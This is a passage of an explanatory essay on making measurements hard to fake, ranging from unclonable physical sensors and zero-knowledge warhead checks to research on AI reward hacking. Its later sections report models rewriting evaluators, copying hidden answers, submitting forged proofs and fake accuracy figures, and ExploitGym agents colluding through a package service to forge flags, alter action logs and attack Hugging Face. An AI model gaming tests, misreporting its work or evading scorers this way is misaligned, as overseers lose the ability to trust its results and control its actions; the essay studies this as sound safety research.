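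In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. If it succeeded, someone could estimate the chance that an incident would look horribly wrong if people investigated it, and the estimate would jump when a system began trying to take over. It would not jump if the takeover left nothing for investigators to notice, as with the photograph in front of the lens. To cover that case, someone would have to ask about whatever normally causes the readings, such as the presence of a diamond, rather than about the readings. Christiano has some ideas about how to specify this, but says they are far from a complete story.

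## Can faking a measurement be made harder than achieving the result?

Even if nobody can recognise a forgery from the mechanism that produced it, the vault's owner can try to make forgery too expensive, as with the camera that cost the security firm 300 a night to fool. If the owner succeeds, a good reading is evidence that the diamond is there.

That example assumed that the firm has no use for the diamond. If it can sell the stone for 10,000, it still profits after spending 300 to hide the theft. Faking therefore has to cost more than guarding plus what the firm would gain from the theft. The relevant cost is also that of the *cheapest* forgery. Five cameras that each cost 300 to fool raise it to 1,500, unless they share a recorder that somebody can corrupt for 50.

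### Hardening the sensors

In the Alignment Research Center post that discusses primality tests, Christiano sketches how developers might block the easy ways to fake a measurement. They would install many redundant sensors, study how sensors can fail, and have red teams of people or AI systems try to fool the sensors. He thinks it is almost absurd to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving any trace.

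Several things could help the defenders. AI systems can also design and test sensors, so people needn't compete with AI unaided. The sensors only have to settle a debate about whether a record *might* be the result of tampering, not establish exactly what happened. The judge can be very conservative and reject any plan whose record contains something odd that the system could have avoided. For example, if the footage goes blank for two seconds, the owner can reject the plan without knowing why it went blank. Finally, many of the most worrying plans involve building another agent to do the tampering, and overseers can watch for that kind of delegation.

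One of Christiano's two main worries about relying on this is that a "sensor reading" may in practice be whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre. An AI system that took over could rewrite the dataset, however good the sensors were. A predictor might learn to forecast either what the lens receives or what the file finally contains. In ordinary training these are the same, so developers can't easily tell which it has learned.

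He also worries about living in a world where the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could, and only the defenders' greater physical power prevents it. One mistaken assumption or outside shock might upset that balance. He describes this as a vague unease that careful analysis of the risks might relieve. But he warns that repeatedly improving the measurements could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. Each improvement stops the clumsier forgeries, which would have given people a warning.

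### Objects that nobody can copy

Cryptographers and arms-control researchers have studied the narrower problem of verifying facts about a place that the other side controls. The usual solution is a sealed sensor that signs each reading with a secret key stored inside it. If the other side extracts the key, it can sign any reading it likes. In *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, Rührmair (2014) asked whether the other side could prove physical facts over an ordinary data link without secret keys or a trusted sensor on its premises.

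His proposals use *physical unclonable functions*, which are objects whose fine structure is so irregular that nobody can make a copy that behaves the same way. An example is a transparent block full of tiny particles. A laser shone through it produces a speckled pattern that depends on where the particles are and on the laser's position and angle. The laser's position and angle are the *challenge*, and the pattern is the *response*. The verifier records the responses to many random challenges, keeps the list secret and hands over the block. Later, the verifier sends a challenge from the list, and only someone who has the block can give the right response.

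If the response also depends on some physical condition, the same procedure can prove that the condition holds:

| Claim | Object | How the response supports the claim | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 20 °C | A chip whose outputs depend on its temperature and on accidents of manufacture | It matches what the verifier recorded at 20 °C | It shows only the chip's own temperature |
| Two objects are a certain distance apart | Two light-scattering blocks, one behind the other | The pattern changes with the gap between them | It doesn't work over metres or more |
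| Someone has destroyed an object | One block sealed inside another | The inner block's own patterns appear only once the outer block is gone | Something recognisable must survive, so a pile of ash won't do |

Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation*, tested the optical and chip-based versions in proof-of-concept experiments.

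The temperature proof assumes that nobody can predict new responses from old ones. Rührmair had suggested a type of chip called a bistable ring, but Xu, Rührmair and colleagues (2015) found in *Security Evaluation and Enhancement of Bistable Ring PUFs* that machine learning could predict its responses. Combining the outputs of more than four such circuits defeated the learning methods they tried, though better methods might still succeed. A company could also exploit the limit in the table by keeping the chip in a separate cold box while letting a refrigerator full of vaccines warm up.

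### A room full of mirrors

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, applied the idea to a whole room, which makes it a fairly direct answer to the problem of the vault. The protocol works like this:

1. The verifier visits once and installs two radio antennas and 20 small metal mirrors, each on its own motor. The two sides then seal the room.
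2. The verifier turns the mirrors to random positions, records how the room scatters radio waves at 100 frequencies, and repeats this many times. The prover must not see this list.
3. From then on, the verifier works remotely. She sends a set of mirror positions from the list, and the prover has to turn the mirrors, take the measurement and reply within a short time limit.
4. The verifier accepts a reply that is close enough to her record, then deletes that entry so that nobody can reuse it.
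5. In between, she sends random positions that she never measured. She can't check those replies, but the prover doesn't know which ones they are and has to answer them all.

The last step leaves the prover perhaps a minute between questions, which is too little time to take something out and rearrange everything else.

The researchers tested this in a six-metre steel shipping container holding empty steel drums. Over four weeks, repeating the same mirror positions gave very similar responses, and different positions gave clearly different ones. Moving one drum by a millimetre detectably changed the response. Moving it by 7.5 millimetres changed the response as much as removing the drum.

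The prover could cheat by measuring every set of mirror positions in advance, but at least 10¹⁸ of them give distinguishable responses, and at 0.4 seconds each this would take about 15 billion years. The prover could also build a copy of the room, but this is hard, and the verifier can make it harder by bringing in irregular objects such as balls of crumpled foil. A full simulation would have to solve for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest supercomputer simulations at the time.

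Machine learning is the least demanding way to fake the responses. With a million recorded responses, the researchers' best neural network still couldn't fool the verifier when 16 or more mirrors were in use. But its errors shrank steadily as it got more data, and Tobisch and colleagues estimate that about 11 million responses would be enough to fool the verifier with 20 mirrors. Collecting them would take around eight weeks. A dishonest prover could therefore record responses for two months without disturbing the room, then empty it and use the model to answer the verifier.

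Adding mirrors increases the number of responses needed to fake the measurement, but only as a power of the number of mirrors. The estimate for 16 mirrors was three million responses, and if the same trend continues, faking a measurement with 40 mirrors would take roughly eight years. A better learning algorithm would shorten that time, which is a concern if the prover is a capable AI system.

The protocol also has to be sensitive enough to detect the changes that matter. The drums were much larger than the radio waves, which were 3 to 10 centimetres long, and removing a single diamond would probably disturb the waves far less. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) show that sensitivity can depend heavily on the range of frequencies used. They tried to detect a needle 0.3 millimetres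 thick by sending radio waves through a desktop computer's case, inserting the needle at 250 different places. With a very wide range of frequencies, the system detected the needle every time. With a narrow range, which is easier to reconcile with radio regulations, it missed 77 percent of the insertions.

They then changed the settings of a panel of 64 switchable reflectors inside the case. With 50 random settings and the same narrow range, the system missed between 36 and 70 percent. The panel also helps against an attacker who has built or simulated a copy of the case, since the attacker doesn't know which setting is in use. As with the sealed room, the method depends on someone having taken a first measurement before any tampering.

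### Comparing warheads without looking inside

In arms control, the verifier may not be allowed to see the outcome. If a country agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that it isn't handing over dummies and keeping the real ones. But warhead designs are secret, and radiation measurements that could identify a warhead would reveal a lot about its design. An electronic device could process the measurements and display only "pass" or "fail", but the country might worry that the device leaks secrets, and the inspectors might worry that the country has rigged it.

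In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret information. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the principle. A host has two cups and wants to convince an inspector that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. Suppose it is 30. The host secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which cup goes into which bucket, the host pours them in, and the inspector counts 100 marbles in each. The inspector already expected 100, so the inspector learns nothing about the 30 from the count.

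Now suppose that the cups contain 30 and 20. The host can prepare buckets with 70 and 80, but the inspector chooses the pairing afterwards. Half the time both buckets end up with 100. Otherwise they end up with 110 and 90, and the inspector knows that the host has cheated. If they play again with freshly prepared buckets, the cheat's chance of survival halves each time:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
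|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escaping detection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 32 |

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A neutron beam passes through the item and hits an array of detectors, vials of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. The host secretly preloads each detector with as many bubbles as a real warhead would prevent from forming. A real warhead then brings every detector to the same total, the number of bubbles the beam would have produced with nothing in its way. The inspector decides at the last minute which prepared array to use with a reference warhead and which with the item under inspection. A host who cheats also risks giving away secrets, because a mismatch leaves a pattern in the detectors.

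In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under a cover. When the pattern matched the reference, the seven detectors showed the same total apart from random variation. The researchers then tested four altered patterns, three of which were easy to detect. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of one steel cube, and a genuine item would produce its result about 1.3 percent of the time. They suggest repeating the test in such cases.

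They also work out what happens with more items. Suppose a host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with one genuine array and nine that match the fakes. The cheat is safe if the inspector happens to give the genuine array to the reference, which has a 1 in 10 chance. Any other assignment creates a mismatch, and if the inspector overlooks mismatches at most 10 percent of the time, the host escapes with a probability of at most

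0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

A panel from Sandia National Laboratories raised several objections to the original proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, point out that the test shows only that the items are the same, so a set of empty containers would pass. The inspectors therefore need a reference warhead that they already believe is real, and someone has to guard it between inspections. One suggestion is to take it from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose. To cheat, a country would then have to keep dummy warheads on missiles it might need to use.

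Repetition also takes much longer than it does for computers, since a single measurement may take from tens of minutes to hours. An honest host can also reveal secrets by accident. If an item sits slightly out of line with its detectors, the edges of its parts show up as too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. Demonstrating that the equipment rejects fakes is hard too, because every rejection reveals something about the secret loading.

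The panel nevertheless liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which reduces the need to trust the equipment. Later work has mostly improved the measurement. For example, Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, showed experimentally that neutrons can be used to check both an item's shape and which isotopes it contains. Their method still needs a trusted reference warhead.

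### Proving where something is

A verifier may also want to know where an object is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a quick reply shows that whoever sent it is nearby. Two verifiers on opposite sides of a site could each send half a question, timed so that the halves meet at the claimed position, and check that the answer reaches them both without delay.

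But two accomplices can defeat this without anyone being at the site. One waits between the site and the first verifier, the other between the site and the second. Each intercepts the nearer verifier's half, keeps a copy and forwards it to the other accomplice. Both accomplices have both halves by the time an honest reply from the site would pass them, so each can send the answer to the nearer verifier exactly on time. Rührmair notes that researchers have also found impossibility results for schemes that send quantum particles, even though nobody can copy those perfectly.

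An object that nobody can copy would block the two accomplices, because only one of them could have it. If each verifier sent the object a separate challenge, it would be too far from at least one verifier to answer in time. However, the verifiers would need to have prepared the object and kept their lists secret.

### Something smaller to trust

Computer-security specialists call the parts of a system that have to work correctly for it to be secure its *trusted computing base*. They try to make it small, because people can examine a small part more thoroughly. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) does this for a fire sensor. The sensor sends its reading together with a proof that the right program ran and produced it, even if an attacker controls all the other software. A safety authority then only has to trust a small piece of hardware. (It also has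 to assume that nobody is holding an ice pack against the sensor.)

Someone holding the hardware may be able to attack that piece too. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) discusses processors with a protected area for sensitive computations. With some well-known designs, it says, users should presume that anyone who gets hold of the chip can read out its signing key and produce false proofs. A chip could instead derive its key from irregularities in its own circuits, but buyers would still need to know that the manufacturer built the circuits as promised. Proposed remedies include imaging chips after manufacture and launching them into space, where they are hard to reach.

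Signed photographs have similar problems. *PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) describes a way to prove that an image is a permitted edit, such as a crop, of an authenticated original. This only helps if the camera signs only photographs it took. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind its image-signing service after a photographer found that one camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken. Even a camera that works perfectly will sign a photograph of another photograph, so a signed picture of a diamond doesn't prove that a diamond was in front of the camera.

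Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, describe a sensor whose trusted part has no electronics. It is a vial of gel that scatters laser light like Rührmair's blocks, and any bubble that forms permanently changes the pattern. To show that a container holds no weapons material, the host exposes it to neutrons with too little energy to make bubbles. Any uranium-235 or plutonium-239 inside gives off higher-energy neutrons that do make them. The inspectors, who recorded the vials' patterns beforehand, then send challenges. The host can answer with its own laser and camera, because it can't work out the right responses without an unchanged vial. The two sides shuffle the vials first, so that the host can't expose dummies and keep the real ones safe elsewhere.

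These methods still require trust, but in something smaller, such as a vial, a secret list or one guarded warhead. We should expect this from the theorem about corrupted rewards, which requires some observations that the verifier already has reason to believe. Moving the trust is still worthwhile. Inspectors can't take a foreign military base apart, but the host can pick a few of their vials at random and destroy them to check what is inside.

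The same applies to a recent proposal for training AI systems, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026), in which a system expresses its reasoning as claims with probabilities. A second model scores the claims immediately but learns only from real events that later show which claims were true. Reddy and Karmakar argue that reality is the only source of reward that a system can't game and can only predict.

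Their experiments support part of this. In one, a learned judge chose from 2,048 short programs, and its choices passed only 10 percent of the checks on average, compared with 83 percent when the researchers ran the programs and picked the best performer. In another, they trained a language model by reinforcement learning against a fixed learned judge, and the reward measured by running the model's code fell by 90 percent. When they kept updating the judge with real results for a tenth of the cases, that reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed judge.

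In these experiments, "reality" meant running a program and recording the result, and the system being trained couldn't alter the record. A claim that the diamond will be in the vault tomorrow has to be checked by observation, and if the check relies on a camera, the claim will be recorded as true when someone puts a photograph in front of the lens. Reddy and Karmakar compare a proof checker to a trusted computing base. For claims about the world, whatever records the outcome has to be trusted in the same way. A system that can act may also make its own predictions come true, for instance by forecasting a power cut and then causing it.

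### Which outcomes these methods can cover

The methods work best when the verifier can examine something in advance and then needs to confirm only that it has stayed the same, matches a reference or has changed in one known way. Storing a diamond and keeping a shipment cold both fit this description. In such cases, honesty can also take far less work than faking. The owner of the sealed room only has to leave it alone, while a cheat needs months of measurements and a very good model.

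People often want AI systems to produce something new, such as a drug, so there is no reference sample to measure in advance. The verifier can still secure some of the evidence, for example by sealing the tablets used in a trial and checking that the thermometers are genuine. But much of the other evidence comes from what patients and doctors report, and a system could influence them without tampering with any instrument.

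Measurements also can't verify that something exists nowhere. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, call the question of whether a country has secret warheads outside the inspection system very important, but their method doesn't address it. A vial can show that one container has no plutonium in it, but the inspectors have to know about the container before they can test it.

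## Do AI systems fake results when faking is cheaper?

A verifier who can't rule out faking can still learn something from a passed test, as long as fakes are rare compared with real successes. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system attempts a task 1,000 times, succeeds 50 times, and passes the test by faking another 20 times. Of the 70 passes, 50 are real, or 71 percent. If the task gets harder and only 5 attempts succeed while 20 fakes still pass, only 5 of the 25 passes are real, or 20 percent.

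| Task | Real successes | Fakes that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Harder | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Harder, with twice as many fakes | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| Impossible | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The test is no worse in the second row than in the first, and the system fakes no more often. A good reading is worth less there because success is rare. The third row shows what happens if difficulty also makes the system fake more often, so it matters whether it does. (Most of the rates below count attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so they can't go straight into the third column.)

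### Rewriting the test

Experiments such as *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) had already investigated tampering by language models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, came across the cases in its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) while measuring how well new models write software and carry out AI research. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program, and the scoring software compared the program's output with the right answer. o3's program found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

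An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on the HCAST tasks and more than 43 times as often on the RE-Bench tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. The model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which makes a loophole easier to find and may also give the model the idea of looking for one. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they ran with different supporting software, so we can't separate these causes by comparing the two sets.

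Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intentions, it answered no 10 times out of 10, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Instructions also made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. According to a table reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with both the original prompt and a prompt with a request not to cheat. It planned to cheat in 95 percent of runs with a prompt requesting methods the designer probably intended, but the increase could be due to chance.

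People who tried METR's tasks were also paid more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. (People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.)

Some of these tasks may have been too hard for o3 to complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this uncertainty by making honest success impossible. It changed the unit tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, a changed test might require the function to return "false" for 7. The main prompts told models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Every pass was therefore fake, as in the last row of the table. With one expected result changed, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks based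 on real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of similar tasks based on programming contests.

The wording of the prompt sometimes had a large effect on cheating. On contest tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest one. On the software projects, a similar change only reduced the rate from 66 to 54 percent. The loosest contest prompt asked the model both to write a correct function and to pass every test, so some of the cheating there may have been a response to conflicting instructions.

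### What training reinforces

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training, which Rogero summarises. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better, perhaps because the model was then following instructions when it cheated. Researchers don't understand well why this helps, and later work found gaps in the method.

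Reinforcement learning seems to make cheating more common. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two models that DeepSeek built on the same base. The model trained mainly on examples cheated in 0.6 percent of runs, while the one trained with reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9 percent. Their training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

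A case from OpenAI's own training shows how this can happen. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. But it found a way to write files into the environment that held the hidden copy, got access to the library and copied it. The copy earned a high reward, so training made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that such cheating had increased over the training runs it reviewed. (Alibaba's Qwen team saw a similar pattern in its own training.)

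### A false proof and a copied answer

Protecting the scoring program doesn't always prevent cheating. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs from Terminal-Bench 3, a collection of tasks for AI agents, in which the agent got full marks by cheating even though the scoring program ran separately from it.

The first task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. The agent submitted a false proof, along with a setting that turned off part of the proof checker. The scoring program rebuilt everything from scratch, as designed, and accepted the proof. A proof checker can protect people from a persuasive but wrong argument only if whoever submits the proof can't choose the checker's settings.

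The second task was to work out which records in some telecoms data belonged together. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. This gave it the correct answer by a forbidden method. In another run, an agent worked out the answer from the records it was supposed to use and got the same score. The finished file doesn't show how the agent produced it, so comparing it with the right answer can't reveal the copying.

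Whether a copied answer is a fake depends on what people want from it. It is good enough for someone who only needs the records sorted, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether the agent can sort new ones. NIST, the US standards agency, takes the second point of view in its background material on cheating. When measuring ability, it considers whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if no explicit rule forbade it. NIST mentions agents that were supposed to fix bugs but instead looked in the project's version history, which contained information about later versions of the code.

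Copying can account for most of the passes on a test. Rogero describes a June 2026 review by Cursor, which makes coding tools. An AI auditor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark and judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. By that count, only 37 percent of the passes were real evidence that the model could solve the problems itself, a share between those in the first two rows of the table.

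### Learning how the scorer works

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, then found that they could leave messages for one another through a service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way in about five days. Within hours, they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one without breaking into anything.

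That would probably have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check the record of their actions for whether they had obtained the flag as intended. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't built that check.

The agents therefore spent much of their later work making a forged success look genuine. Some tried to replace the target program with one easier to break into. Others tried to alter the records of their actions or interfere with the scorer. A few ended their own runs to set off traps that would send back information about how the scorer worked.

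About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some were looking for solutions to particular tasks, the motive OpenAI emphasises in its account. METR had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI systems to analyse the transcripts, so it is uncertain how common each motive was.

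The agents expected a check on the mechanism behind the reading. This made faking take more effort, since a forged flag now also needed a convincing history. When the vault's owner made forgery harder, the security firm went back to guarding the diamond. An agent with an impossible task had no honest work to go back to, so the added difficulty led it to forge more elaborately.

Giving models a way to report that a task can't be done may reduce cheating. In an experiment with impossible software tasks, Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

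### Do harder tasks lead to more cheating?

Thaman tested this with a standard and a hard version of each task. Both versions had the same loopholes, but the hard one had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks. A typical honest solution took 12 actions in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. Five of the 13 models appear below.

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Cheating, standard | Cheating, hard |
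|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions, and the average rate doubled from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. Chance could explain the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it almost certainly doesn't explain an increase in all 13 models.

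Making faking harder reduced it. One task, finding certain entries in a large log file, took about eight steps to do honestly. In one run, o3 instead found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. After Thaman removed access to that file, o3 did the work honestly. Across all models and tasks, such changes reduced cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the share of tasks solved stayed almost the same, at about 83 percent. These tasks could be solved honestly, and most models did so once the shortcuts were gone.

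In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) similarly found that cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. They hid the solution to a puzzle in a folder the model could open and put an exploitable bug in the game's code, then made the games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses at a hidden word. Cheating fell when the hack itself was harder to use. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) looked at eight models on twenty coding tasks and also reports that more of the models tended to cheat on tasks at the limit of what they could do.

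The ExploitGym tasks also fit this pattern. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board.

Even so, difficulty and pressure don't always lead to more cheating. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the contest tasks with one changed test, even though all of them were impossible. When Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be replaced if they lost, the Claude and Gemini models they tested cheated less often than without the threat.

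In the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt to cheat came 60 percent of the way through, after the agent had done some legitimate work. The agents may have turned to cheating when the honest approach stalled, or they may have needed that long to find a loophole.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero reports that Cursor also found more cheating among more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

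In *SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, more capable models gamed the tests less, according to Rogero. The benchmark gives agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. It then compares the share of tests the code passes in one set with the share it passes in a second, held-out set. If the code does much better on the first set, the agent has probably fitted it to those tests instead of solving the task.

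*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6 percent. AISI found no clear trend in cheating and concludes that it depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on the model's abilities.

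Thaman's results support that conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved the most standard tasks of the 13 models, at 88.5 and 87.9 percent. But o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 cheated in none. The three models that solved the fewest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, each cheated in less than 1 percent of runs.

Mixed evidence isn't surprising, since greater ability makes a task easier both to do and to fake. A better programmer needs shortcuts less often but can also find more of them. Which effect is larger depends on the task, and training can change what a model does with the shortcuts it finds.

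The ways capable models can cheat have changed more clearly. The agent playing CoastRunners learned by trial and error to loop through the same targets. Nine years later, o3 rewrote evaluators, and in 2026 agents divided up the work of deceiving a scorer.

### Tampering and milder shortcuts

Many of these cases don't involve tampering with the measuring process. For example, an agent that copies an answer from the web may have the right answer, but an agent's score is worthless if it has replaced the evaluator.

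Thaman separates tampering, such as editing the scoring code, from five other kinds of cheating. The two most common kinds were skipping required steps, at 31 percent of cases, and using leaked answers, at 24 percent. Tampering therefore made up at most about a quarter of cases overall, but it was one of the two main kinds for o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

That category leaves out some outright forgeries. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures and passed the automatic checks. Thaman classifies this as skipping steps, but it is also a forgery, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero reported good results for a model that didn't exist.

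OpenAI found that most cheating in its training runs consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history. The more ambitious tampering in July mostly failed. In at least 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents made it look as though they had run a different command than the one they had run, but only in small tests. METR didn't see any agent successfully edit the original records.

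In the two-player games that Roth and colleagues ran, models also interfered less often than they looked at hidden information. On average, the 12 models read their opponent's secret instructions in 17.5 percent of trials, but tried to influence the opponent by adding to what it would read in only 3.8 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for most of the second average, trying this in 31.4 percent of its trials.

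### Tests that offer bait

The highest rates of cheating tend to come from tests with easy shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents cheated in 57.1 percent of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. This result doesn't show how often ordinary work contains such shortcuts. If one ordinary task in 50 had one, and agents used it as often as they did in *BAITBENCH*, they would cheat on about 1 percent of ordinary tasks.

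Some of the recorded cheating may also be innocent. Roth and colleagues count any opening of the hidden solution file as cheating, although their standard instructions don't forbid looking at other files. They acknowledge that a model might open the file out of curiosity or set off a planted bug by accident.

For their corpus, Zheng and colleagues had people examine 456 runs drawn from more than 31,000 public ones, and 69 percent of the 456 contained cheating. Some of the cheating had been deliberately elicited, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat when nobody encourages them.

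But high rates of cheating also occur without planted bait. Rogero cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode test. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problems users reported. That may be true of its twenty tasks, but Cursor found a lot of copying when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a different benchmark.

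Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2 percent of sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. The sessions came from people's own projects, so nobody had planted a shortcut to test the model.

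The software around a model makes a large difference too. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. Results from an unprotected research system may therefore greatly overstate how often customers would see this behavior. They are more relevant to AI companies' internal work, where models may run without those protections.

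Impossible tasks also occur by accident, outside tests like ImpossibleBench. ExploitGym included some that its developers hadn't intended. AISI accidentally made one of its own tests unsolvable by misconfiguring it, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. In May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training tasks had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the files by breaking through the software-installation service.

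## How well do current methods catch faked results, and at what cost?

When a real result and a fake one give the same readings, a detector needs other information, such as the calculations inside the system or a record of what the system did. An AI judge can also test the finished work more thoroughly than the original check did.

### When every sensor agrees

Roger and colleagues, who turned the vault into thousands of Python programs, wanted to know whether a model's internal calculations reveal tampering. Each of their datasets has a *trusted set*, where the measurements always match the outcome, and an *untrusted set*, where tampering sometimes happens and the developer doesn't know when. When all the measurements are positive, the case is a *real positive* if the diamond is there and a *fake positive* if it is gone. The detector has to tell these apart without having seen any fakes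 labelled as such.

The trusted programs use 29 simple action templates, which never make all the measurements falsely positive. The untrusted programs add 76 harder templates, such as replacing the vault with an imitation. Of the 20,000 untrusted programs used for training, 40 percent are real positives and 10 percent are fake positives. The measurements disagree in another 15 percent and are all negative in the rest.

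The researchers trained a small language model to predict the three measurements from a program's text. Predicting whether a vault will seem to hold a diamond may require determining whether it actually does. They then trained detectors on top of this model, including *probes*, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as input.

| Technique | What the detector learns | Score |
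|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | To distinguish trusted programs from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | To distinguish trusted from untrusted programs, among those with all measurements positive | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | To predict whether all measurements will be positive, without training this prediction on untrusted programs where they are | 0.89 |

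The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

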